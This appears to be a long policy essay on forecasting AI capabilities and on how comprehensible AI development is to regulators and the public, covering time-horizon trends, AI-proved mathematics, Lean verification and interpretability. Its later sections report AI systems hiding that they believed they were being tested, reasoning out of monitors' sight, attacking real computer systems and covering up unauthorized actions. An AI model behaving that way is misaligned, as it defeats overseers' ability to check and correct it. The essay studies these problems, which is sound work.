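When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so researchers can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic adapted its index from a public one by the research group Epoch AI and added tests, most of them internal, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable (see the reference page *Epoch AI*).

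In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026), Ivanov estimated that about half of the progress in open-weight models (52%, with a margin from 35% to 75%) came from something other than a lower loss. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months, and predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The result hardly depended on whether Ivanov measured loss on code or on ordinary web text, which weakens Ord's objection somewhat. Ivanov isn't sure that the proportion is the same for closed models.

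For a time, OpenAI's models probably depended even more on other improvements. Mowshowitz writes in Don't Worry About the Vase that pretraining changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models. A forecaster who watched only the loss would have thought that AI had almost stopped improving.

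### Gains that do not come from the base model

Some improvements happen after a developer has finished training a model, which makes them particularly hard to forecast. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls these "non-model gains" and divides them into three kinds. Inference gains come from using more computation to answer a question. Systems gains come from tools and software built around a model. Asset gains come from giving a model something its developer never had, such as classified data.

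Extra computation at the time of use helps a model mainly by letting it work through a longer chain of thought, or make several attempts and keep the best. If a model solves a problem in 10% of independent attempts and a program can check the answers, 20 attempts give it an 88% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). Extra attempts are especially useful in mathematics and programming, where answers are often easy to check, and help less where nobody can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one.

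Inference gains can also make a small model perform like a larger one. Goemans and colleagues cite a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 4 billion weights that matched larger reasoning models such as o3-mini by combining its attempts in a new way. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. These models are no longer at the frontier, but the method is not specific to them. A forecast of what a model can do needs to include how much its user is willing to spend on inference.

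Improving the system built around a model often takes few resources, and anyone can copy the method once it is public. Google's Big Sleep combined a model with a debugger and a tool for browsing code, and became the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Attackers can also build such systems, as a Chinese state-sponsored group did in the autumn of 2025 when it built a complex one around Anthropic's Claude Code. Developers try to anticipate such uses when they test a model, but they can't try every tool and every way of organising a team of agents. Anticipating these uses may get harder as models improve, because better models can use more elaborate systems.

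Asset gains are probably the hardest to predict from outside. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have. A government could combine a public model with secret data on software flaws, and neither the developer nor independent forecasters would know how capable the result was. It is unclear how common such large gains are, because few people have the restricted data needed to find out.

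### Trends in test scores and time horizons

Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by extending the trend in test results directly. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of doing this. Some predicted an agent's score straight from its release date or training compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, such as a rating based on people's preferences between models, then used that to predict the score. The researchers tested each method on past data by giving it only earlier results and comparing its predictions with later ones.

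Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a similar check on four measures of progress, including its own index and METR's time horizons. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, and judged them mainly by their forecast errors over the next six months. On three measures, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models, gave the best forecasts. The line for reasoning models rose two to three times as steeply. But several accelerating curves did almost as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

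Extending a trend works well until developers find a new way to improve their models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the group's index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Two trend lines fit the past scores better than one, but a forecaster in early 2024 could not have drawn the second because there were no reasoning models to fit it to.

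The fourth measure, an index of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, did not accelerate. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Also, only about a year of the data came from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. All three measures that did accelerate are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics, and progress in law or management may have been different.

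To measure a model's time horizon, METR's researchers record or estimate how long each of a set of tasks would take a skilled person. They then fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with a two-hour horizon is expected to fail about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours. In the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), horizons for an 80% success rate were about a fifth as long. Models also did much worse on messy, loosely specified tasks.

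That study found that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The pace then rose. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, with horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The estimate depends on which tasks METR uses. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, expanded METR's collection from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated the horizons again. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though most of the tasks were the same. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimate also depends on the starting date. With the new tasks, the doubling time was 196 days from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024.

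Long tasks are also scarce, and timing people on them is expensive. The January collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a plausible range of 170 to 729. Measurement gets harder as models improve, because a test can't precisely measure the horizon of a model that succeeds at nearly every task in it.

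If horizons double every d months, they grow by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. Starting from 27 hours, the results are:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Horizon after one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16 times | 432 hours | 256 times |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 272 hours | 102 times |
| 5 months | 5 times | 143 hours | 28 times |

After one year, the fastest forecast gives a horizon three times as long as the slowest, and after two years, nine times as long. Forecasts of when AI will reach a given horizon differ less. A horizon of 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, would arrive in mid-2028 if the doubling time is three months and in mid-2029 if it is five. These trends are therefore more useful to a government that needs to know roughly when to be ready than to one that needs to know how capable AI will be on a particular day. Both calculations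 assume a steady pace, which the record since 2019 gives little reason to expect.

### Forecasts by people

Human forecasters, who can consider factors that a trend line leaves out, have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to predict AI's scores on several benchmarks. The best model could then solve 6.9% of the problems in MATH, a set of questions from school mathematics competitions. Forecasters expected this to reach 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by 2025. It reached 50.3% by June 2022, so AI had made almost four years of expected progress in one. They also underestimated progress on a broad exam of academic and professional knowledge, but slightly overestimated it on a test of robust image recognition.

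More recently, experts and specialist forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with about 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated it most. AI researchers underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a good forecast would have been six to 18 months.

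This doesn't prove that company leaders are better forecasters in general. They have commercial reasons to predict fast progress, and Todd tested their forecasts over a period of unusually fast progress. They also know about unreleased models. The December report on 凤凰网 describes three on Anthropic's charts, and the newest is clearly more capable than the company's best public model.

Forecasts of more distant events still differ widely. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, all predicted that AI would probably overtake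 the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The panel's milestone is much broader, which explains part of the gap. The forecasters must also disagree about how quickly better AI research would lead to AI that can do everything else.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an earlier milestone, AI that a company would keep even if that meant losing all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasts had barely changed, but the group was less satisfied with basing them on time horizons, because nobody knew how long a horizon AI would need to replace human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The group now prefers to ask how much AI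 speeds up the engineers who use it.

In August Kokotajlo still gave only a 50% chance of superhuman AI researchers before 2029. He changed his mind because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR thought the true speed could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Forecasters should respond to new evidence, but a forecast date that moves by a year or more in three months is a poor basis for a law that takes two years to pass.

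It also isn't certain that AI caused the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running collection of posts begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that the speed of Anthropic's progress doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. In that case its progress should continue at the new speed, whereas it should keep getting faster if AI is speeding up its own development. These possibilities look almost identical in the first few months but lead to very different forecasts for 2028.

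### The mathematics results of 2026

In mid-2025, the best AI results in mathematics were gold-medal scores by models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open research problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that these results fully solved 63% of the problems and settled special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures. The average result took about three hours of the computation available to ordinary ChatGPT Pro subscribers.

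The results surprised many of the people best placed to judge them. Among the reactions collected in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had considered one of the theorems "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to recognise a favourite technique of his own in the solutions to two very different problems. These mathematicians couldn't predict how soon AI would solve the problems, even though they knew them extremely well.

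On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematicians' papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Extending the historical rate of less than one a year would have given a forecast of one at most for those six months.

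Earlier AI results were not a reliable guide either. OpenAI had announced that its model solved 45% of the problems it attempted. Applying that rate to the roughly 4,000 problems behind the October release would have given a forecast of about 1,800 results, almost five times the actual number. The success rate depended heavily on which problems the company chose. OpenAI staff had seen AI solve problems that researchers had thought about for years, with the solutions appearing in their work chat. They could have warned mathematicians that something had changed, even if they couldn't have predicted which theorem would be next.

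## What it means for AI development to be comprehensible

A warning is useful only to people who understand it. Someone who hears that AI has begun to prove famous theorems may still not know whether their job or their bank account is at risk.

Whether AI development is comprehensible depends on who needs to understand it and what they have to decide. An engineer deciding how to change a model's training needs far more detail than a parent deciding whether a child should use the model, so the same development can be comprehensible to the parent but not to the engineer. Comprehensible development doesn't require complete understanding. Even a frontier model's developers don't have that, and they couldn't meet a goal that demanded it.

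### Four things to understand

Understanding AI can mean understanding a model's inner workings, its behaviour, the process that produced it or its likely consequences. With a chatbot that gives medical advice, for example, a researcher studying its inner workings might ask which calculations lead it to recommend one drug over another. A doctor cares more about its behaviour, such as how often it recommends the wrong drug and to which patients. A regulator might examine the development process, including what the company did when tests revealed mistakes. A health minister would want to know the consequences, such as whether people will stop seeing doctors.

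Understanding one of these doesn't guarantee understanding the others. Forecasting programs can predict a reasoning model's behaviour without explaining how it works. OpenAI's staff know their development process in detail, but the results of large training runs still sometimes surprise them. Even with a perfect account of how the chatbot works, the minister wouldn't know how patients will respond to it.

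People may want an explanation of a single output or of the whole system, which *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* (Pi, 2023) calls local and global explanations. In 2020, the UK government cancelled A-level exams because of the pandemic and used an algorithm to estimate students' grades. A student who got a low grade needed a local explanation, while the government needed a global one because the algorithm systematically marked down students from minority and low-income communities. According to Pi, the government couldn't explain why this happened and eventually went back to teachers' estimates. Global explanations are harder to produce and may reveal trade secrets, but local ones can't show whether a system treats people consistently.

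### What regulators and citizens need to know

A regulator with the power to restrict frontier models should be able to answer at least these questions:

| Regulator's question | Good enough answer |
|---|---|
| Which models is the company training or using internally? | A current list, with the compute and purpose of each, that inspectors can check against company records |
| What dangerous things can the model do? | Results from tests that give the model the tools and budget a serious attacker would have, and a list of what the tests missed |
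| How often does it break its rules? | A rate with a margin of error, from situations that resemble real use |
| How could its safeguards fail? | A report from outsiders who tried to defeat them |
| Can the company stop it? | A successful drill, with the time it took and the name of the person in charge |

Citizens need less technical detail, but some of their questions are broader:

| Citizen's question | Good enough answer |
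|---|---|
| Is AI involved in decisions about me? | A clear notice before or at the time of the decision |
| What can I rely on it for? | A few common uses where it works and a few where it often fails |
| What are companies trying to build next? | A plain description of their goals and of what they don't yet know |
| How might this affect my work and safety? | A range of likely outcomes, including where experts disagree |
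| Who decides, and how can I object? | A named body, a way to contact it and a deadline for its reply |

How precise an answer needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose a regulator will block a model if it raises a novice's chance of making a dangerous virus by more than 5 percentage points. An estimate of 0 to 2 points is precise enough to decide, but an estimate of 4 to 6 points isn't, even though the range is just as narrow, because it includes the threshold. Sometimes the best answer is that nobody knows, and a regulator can act on that too, for example by requiring another test.

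The simplest way to find out whether a group understands something is to ask its members questions and mark their answers. A company could show its public summary of a new model to a few hundred people, then ask them what the model does badly. Counting downloads of the summary wouldn't measure how well people understood it.

### Transparency, explainability, interpretability and trust

Transparency is the release of information, whether or not its recipients can use it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses the word more broadly. Its *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first intergovernmental standard on AI, includes a principle on transparency and explainability. According to the OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, transparency includes telling people when they are dealing with AI and enabling them to understand how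 developers train and operate it. Transparency doesn't generally require companies to release source code or datasets, which may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome.

The OECD uses "explainability" to mean enabling people affected by an AI system's output to understand how the system arrived at it, so that they can challenge it. It warns that this can make some systems less accurate, because developers may have to reduce the number of variables to one that people can understand. Comprehensible development also includes the question of what AI companies will build next year. Explaining why a bank's AI refused a loan helps the applicant but doesn't answer that question. Pi notes that a set of Chinese ethical norms for AI also lists explainability and comprehensibility separately.

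Interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings. It could help experts answer some of the regulator's questions, such as whether a model has a hidden goal. But a legislator may not understand its findings, and a regulator can learn which models a company is training without them.

Trust is different from understanding, though the two are easy to confuse because companies often want both. People can trust a product they don't understand, and learning more about it may rightly make them trust it less. If a chatbot invents one in 20 of its references, a user who learns this understands the chatbot better, but she will probably trust it less and start checking the references. A survey showing that the public trusts AI is therefore poor evidence that the public understands it.

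### The familiarity principle

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, July 2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri points out that AI systems already have power over people, since they rank speech and filter job applicants. He argues that good performance isn't enough to make this power legitimate, and that people also need to believe someone is exercising it rightfully.

Abiri's familiarity principle holds that people are more likely to recognise rules as rightful when the rules and the reasons for them come in forms people can learn and reuse. He bases this partly on Sheila Jasanoff's idea of "civic epistemologies", the ways a society publicly tests claims and decides which to believe. One country may trust court judgments most, while another trusts expert committees. He also draws on the philosopher John Dewey's view that people find their way around through repeated contact with stable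 rules and categories. Food labels work like this, since anyone who has learned to read one can read the next.

Abiri recommends that each important AI system have a plain-language rulebook that explains what the system is for, what it must not do and which factors affect its decisions. Its publishers should keep the categories stable, announce changes in advance and give reasons for the major ones. They should also publish a short summary for everyone, always in the same place, with links to more detail for researchers and campaigners. If nobody can explain individual decisions, Abiri accepts substitutes, such as short letters giving reasons for serious decisions and a way to have someone reconsider them.

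To be comprehensible, AI development should let ordinary people find the rules, understand what the system is doing and foresee outcomes well enough to act. Foreseeing outcomes requires the system to be somewhat predictable. For example, someone who knows how a benefits system treats a missed appointment can avoid missing one.

The principle usefully corrects the idea that companies should simply publish more. Abiri wants them to publish fewer documents, in a form people can use. But acceptance is a different goal from understanding, and familiar forms can lead people to accept things they shouldn't. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in which legal form alone made policies in China, including online censorship, seem more legitimate. He warns against "legitimacy-washing", where an organisation publishes rules that don't constrain it. A rulebook therefore also needs to be accurate, and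 somebody has to check that the company follows it.

Abiri doesn't think any single design can win recognition everywhere, which complicates an international goal. Countries could share test results but would probably have to explain them to their citizens in different ways. Frontier AI also develops so fast that categories people have just learned may soon stop fitting the models.

### A disclosure too large to read

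OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release contained 722 manuscripts. A mathematician who read one a week would need almost 14 years to finish them, and nobody is an expert in every subject they cover. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) calls the results astonishing and important, but most of the write-ups "impenetrable".

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after it released 722 of them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) notes that OpenAI had warned that some results could have problems. OpenAI had also said how many problems the model attempted and how much computation it used. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions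 summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and Leech and colleagues note that only those ten came with the prompts. OpenAI released a lot of information, but most readers couldn't have used it to work out which results were correct.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. People still have to confirm that the theorem in the code matches the one in the manuscript, but they can leave the proof to the computer. In an earlier collection of AI-generated proofs, from August 2026, the checked proofs took up 20.6 megabytes, while the statements that people still had to check took up 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1 (Kallel, 2026, *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*).

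But the short part can be difficult to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the example of someone who tries to write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3

Fermat's Last Theorem could be written in Lean, a proof-checking language, as the claim that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. This looks right, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and the equation holds when a, b and c are all zero, so the claim is false. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026) points out that an AI could then produce a valid, computer-checked proof that "Fermat's Last Theorem" is false. A mistake in the formal statement can also make a theorem trivially true. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a theorem about the physics of gases that passed Lean's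 check even though one class of objects it referred to contained only the zero function. A human reviewer caught the problem.

Xena found that the Lean code for around 38 of 290 OpenAI theorems didn't state the manuscript's main theorem. For example, OpenAI presented one manuscript as a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the code covers only a corollary, so Lean hasn't checked the main result. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it had, but a reader who saw only that the manuscript came with Lean code could easily have thought so.

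If a company published thousands of pages of safety tests, regulators would face a similar problem without Lean to help them. They would need an index of the main claims, the evidence for each and the points that require human judgement. With that index, they could find answers to their questions even if the disclosure were too long to read in full.

### Does a checked proof give understanding?

A checked proof can assure people that a theorem is true without helping them understand why. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) illustrates the difference with the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100. Adding them one by one gives 5,050. But if you write the numbers forwards in one row and backwards in a row underneath, each of the 100 columns adds up to 101. The two rows together make 10,100, so one row makes 5,050. Both methods give the answer, but the second also shows why it is right and how to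 find the sum from 1 to 1,000.

Mathematicians had this argument long before modern AI. In the 1970s, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The proof was too long for anyone to check by hand. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) recounts that the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that people knew the theorem was true only as they know the result of an experiment. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston attributed the controversy to "a continuing desire for human understanding" and thought it had little to do with doubts about the proof.

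Many reactions to AI's results come from the same desire. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) imagines a computer producing a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have known the theorem was true, but would have missed the ideas about modularity that made the real proof important to the rest of number theory. This has partly happened with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Avigad and colleagues say there seems to be little doubt that it is correct, though the written proof is "mostly incomprehensible".

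Some statistical evidence also suggests that AI writes less digestible proofs. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) measured how much of the possible logical compression different proofs achieved. AI-written formal proofs achieved 31%, compared with 73% for proofs in mathlib, a large library built mainly by people. A short proof can still be hard to follow, so this is only indirect evidence about how easy the proofs are to understand.

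When people had to read a proof to check it, they usually came to understand it along the way. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) argues that checking by computer removes this by-product and leaves results that are "verified but rootless". Understanding can still come later. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. Five mathematicians published a more digestible version of the argument the same day, and others have since built on the result. Jeremy Avigad has argued that some formal proofs offer a different kind of understanding from the one mathematicians usually seek. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) accepts this but replies that correctness alone is still not enough.

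Whether a checked proof is comprehensible enough depends on what the reader needs to know. An engineer who only wants to use a formula needs to know that it is true and when it applies, but a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to another problem needs to know how it works.

### A clear summary that is wrong

Suppose a company states in a one-page summary that its new model refuses to help with biological weapons. The company tested the model only in English, and the model answers the same requests in Welsh. Everyone who reads the summary will understand it, but many will answer confidently and wrongly when asked whether the model will help with biological weapons.

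AI development is comprehensible only if people can correctly answer their questions about it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguished understanding from accuracy in its 2021 principles for explainable AI. Users should be able to understand an explanation, and the explanation should correctly reflect how the system produced its output.

Good writing may have become a less reliable sign of accuracy. *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* warns that AI trained only for formal correctness could write "odorless" proofs, which resemble well-written ones but lack the context a skilled human author would supply. Readers usually can't detect an error from a polished summary alone. Somebody with access to the evidence has to check the summary, which should state who checked it and what they examined.

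### A reliable model that nobody can explain

Suppose an AI makes fewer mistakes than radiologists when reading chest scans from 100,000 patients, but nobody can explain how. A hospital with similar patients and equipment understands the model's behaviour well enough to decide whether to use it, but doesn't know whether it will work with a new scanner. The model might rely on a mark that the old scanner leaves on each image. Researchers might discover this by studying the model's inner workings, or the hospital could test the model on images from the new scanner.

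Rare failures are a bigger problem. If a model has no serious failures in n independent trials, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. After 100,000 such trials, the rate could be as high as 3 in 100,000, and a model used a million times a day would then fail about 30 times a day. A regulator also learns less from good test results when attackers are looking for situations the testers never tried, which is normal for frontier models. An unexplained model can be comprehensible enough for routine hospital work but not for a decision where one failure could be catastrophic.

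### Explanations that come from another AI

The easiest way to understand one of OpenAI's manuscripts may be to ask an AI to explain it. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) encourages something similar in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), asking companies to have a model rewrite each proof in the style of a traditional paper, with a friendly introduction.

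The proof assistant Lean can verify a proof, but not an AI's explanation of why the theorem is true. That explanation could be plausible but mistaken, and a reader who doesn't understand the proof might never notice. Readers can test the explanation by trying to solve a related problem with the method it taught them, then checking their answer some other way.

Even Lean increasingly depends on AI. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, reports that AI agents are very effective at finding flaws in its kernel, the part that checks proofs. Under close human supervision, Anthropic's Claude has now written another kernel and proved it consistent. The official Lean kernel checked that proof, but users don't have to rely on that kernel alone. They can run the same proof through several kernels, including one translated into a different programming language, and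 the same bug is unlikely to affect all of them.

People could compare explanations from several AIs in the same way, though this would help less if the models had similar training and tended to make the same mistakes. For most questions about AI, no program can check answers the way Lean checks proofs. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* observes that exact tests exist only where people have fixed the rules beforehand, as in games, formal mathematics and programs with tests. Nobody has such rules for certifying an AI's explanation of why a new model is safe. But testers can check what the explanation predicts. If an AI claims that a model refuses certain requests because of one suspicious word, testers can change the word and see whether the model still refuses.

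### When it is reasonable to rely on experts

Citizens can reasonably rely on experts to check proofs and safety tests for AI if the experts are competent, can examine the evidence and are free to report what they find. People similarly use bridges without understanding the engineering.

AGMAI is an encouraging example of how experts can make a company's work easier to understand without having any power over it. OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board. With the company's agreement, they instead formed an independent group of nine, which includes Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. AGMAI publishes its recommendations, and its members are unpaid. Martin Hairer, a member, explains in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026) that they accepted no limits on their public statements apart from confidentiality. The group began its September recommendations by asking AI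 companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on unreleased models, which is a good sign of independence. A week later, OpenAI released the 722 manuscripts and said it was important to continue such tests.

Experts should also be clear about what they have checked. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who runs the Xena blog, to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He said he couldn't make any claims until he had seen the code compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) warns that several favourable reports can make a question look settled when it isn't. Readers need to know which arguments the reviewers worked through and which they took from earlier papers. One expert's approval is also much stronger evidence when others have had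 a chance to disagree. The audit describes an earlier OpenAI proof attempt that looked likely to be correct until other experts criticised it.

A public record of forecasts can help people choose between experts whose arguments they can't follow. If one group has made 50 predictions about new models and another has made none, citizens can use the first group's Brier score, a measure of forecast accuracy, to judge how reliable that group is. The score doesn't help them judge its predictions about rare disasters.

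Experts can't answer every question for citizens, because some questions are about values. A panel might estimate that releasing a model would raise the annual chance of a deadly attack from 1% to 2%, while speeding up the development of new medicines. The panel's knowledge of viruses doesn't give it special authority to decide whether faster progress on medicines is worth the added risk. Citizens can rely on the panel for the estimate, but they still need to understand what the choice is, who would bear the risk and how to object.

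## What developers, regulators and the public now understand

Anthropic's interpretability team has lowered its ambitions for explaining frontier models, despite having some of the best access to them. The team used to concentrate on working out a model's full mechanism by breaking the network into parts that people can interpret and describing how those parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into ordinary text is proving tractable.

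Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) described a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which experiments could measure progress. Neither team has shown that a full explanation is impossible, but both are among the best-placed groups in the world to look for one, and they no longer make it their main goal. A policy that depends on having one soon would therefore be unwise.

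### Translating a model's internal activity

As a model processes text, it produces activations, long lists of numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. The activations contain much of what the model has worked out so far, but a person looking at them sees only numbers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to turn them into sentences. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. The first copy receives an activation, h, and writes a description of it. The second copy sees only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. If its attempt is ĥ, training aims, in simplified form, to minimise

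‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. The description has to be specific because the second copy has only the description to work from. If the first copy wrote "something about France" every time France came up, the second couldn't distinguish a question about French wine from one about French taxes, and the reconstruction would be poor.

This training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, or even readable. In principle, the two copies could score very well using a private code in which "Paris" meant something unrelated to Paris. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still read as plausible interpretations and became more informative during training on three Claude models. For example, they revealed a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the conversation. The researchers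 also checked their case studies with other methods. This evidence makes it unlikely that the descriptions are written entirely in a private code, but a particular sentence could still be wrong, because the copy that writes them is a language model, and language models sometimes fill gaps with likely-sounding details.

Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. The descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Staff who read only its answers and written reasoning would have missed this. A model might behave differently when it thinks the situation is real, so this belief affects how much people should trust the test results.

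In another experiment, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with the translation tool did better than agents without it, and could succeed even when they had no access to the model's training data. Because researchers plant the flaw in experiments like this, they can check whether an explanation is correct. But a flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training may be harder to find.

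Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but its interpretability team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main safeguard. They work best on narrow questions, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested in a particular case. They don't show why training produced a model that thinks this way.

The tools may also widen the gap in understanding between AI companies' staff and everyone else. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code, along with trained versions for popular open models, so anyone can use the tools on those models. But a closed model's activations stay on the company's servers, so outsiders who want to know what the translations of Claude's activations show have to rely on Anthropic's account or get inside access.

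### Written reasoning is becoming less informative

Staff need to look inside models partly because the models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, studies this as "monitorability". Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence.

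In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reported the results of a research review and 25 interviews with experts from AI companies, government, academia and non-profit groups. It found that existing oversight methods largely work, but depend on features of current models that may not last, such as reasoning in text that people can read. It also identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse.

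*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that by December many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

Developers have noticed the same trend in their own models. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The companies have little to gain from publicising this, which makes their evidence more convincing.

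The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether developers will switch to designs in which a model reasons entirely in its internal state, which would remove one of the best sources of oversight. They also disagreed about whether watching a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm if its reasoning were hidden. AISI warned that nobody routinely measures many of the relevant properties, so some of the loss of oversight could go unnoticed. A company could publish as much about each new model as about the last, even while its own staff understood each one less.

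Developers are putting more effort into understanding particular failures. Lindsey says that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has invested heavily in finding out why. The company has published several of these investigations, including one into an incident during AISI's cybersecurity tests. Such work can prevent a failure from recurring, but it comes after the harm, and the next failure may have a different cause.

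### What the law entitles regulators to learn

Regulators know mainly what companies tell them, so it matters what the law obliges companies to tell. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on this:

| Law | Takes effect | Notable information | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
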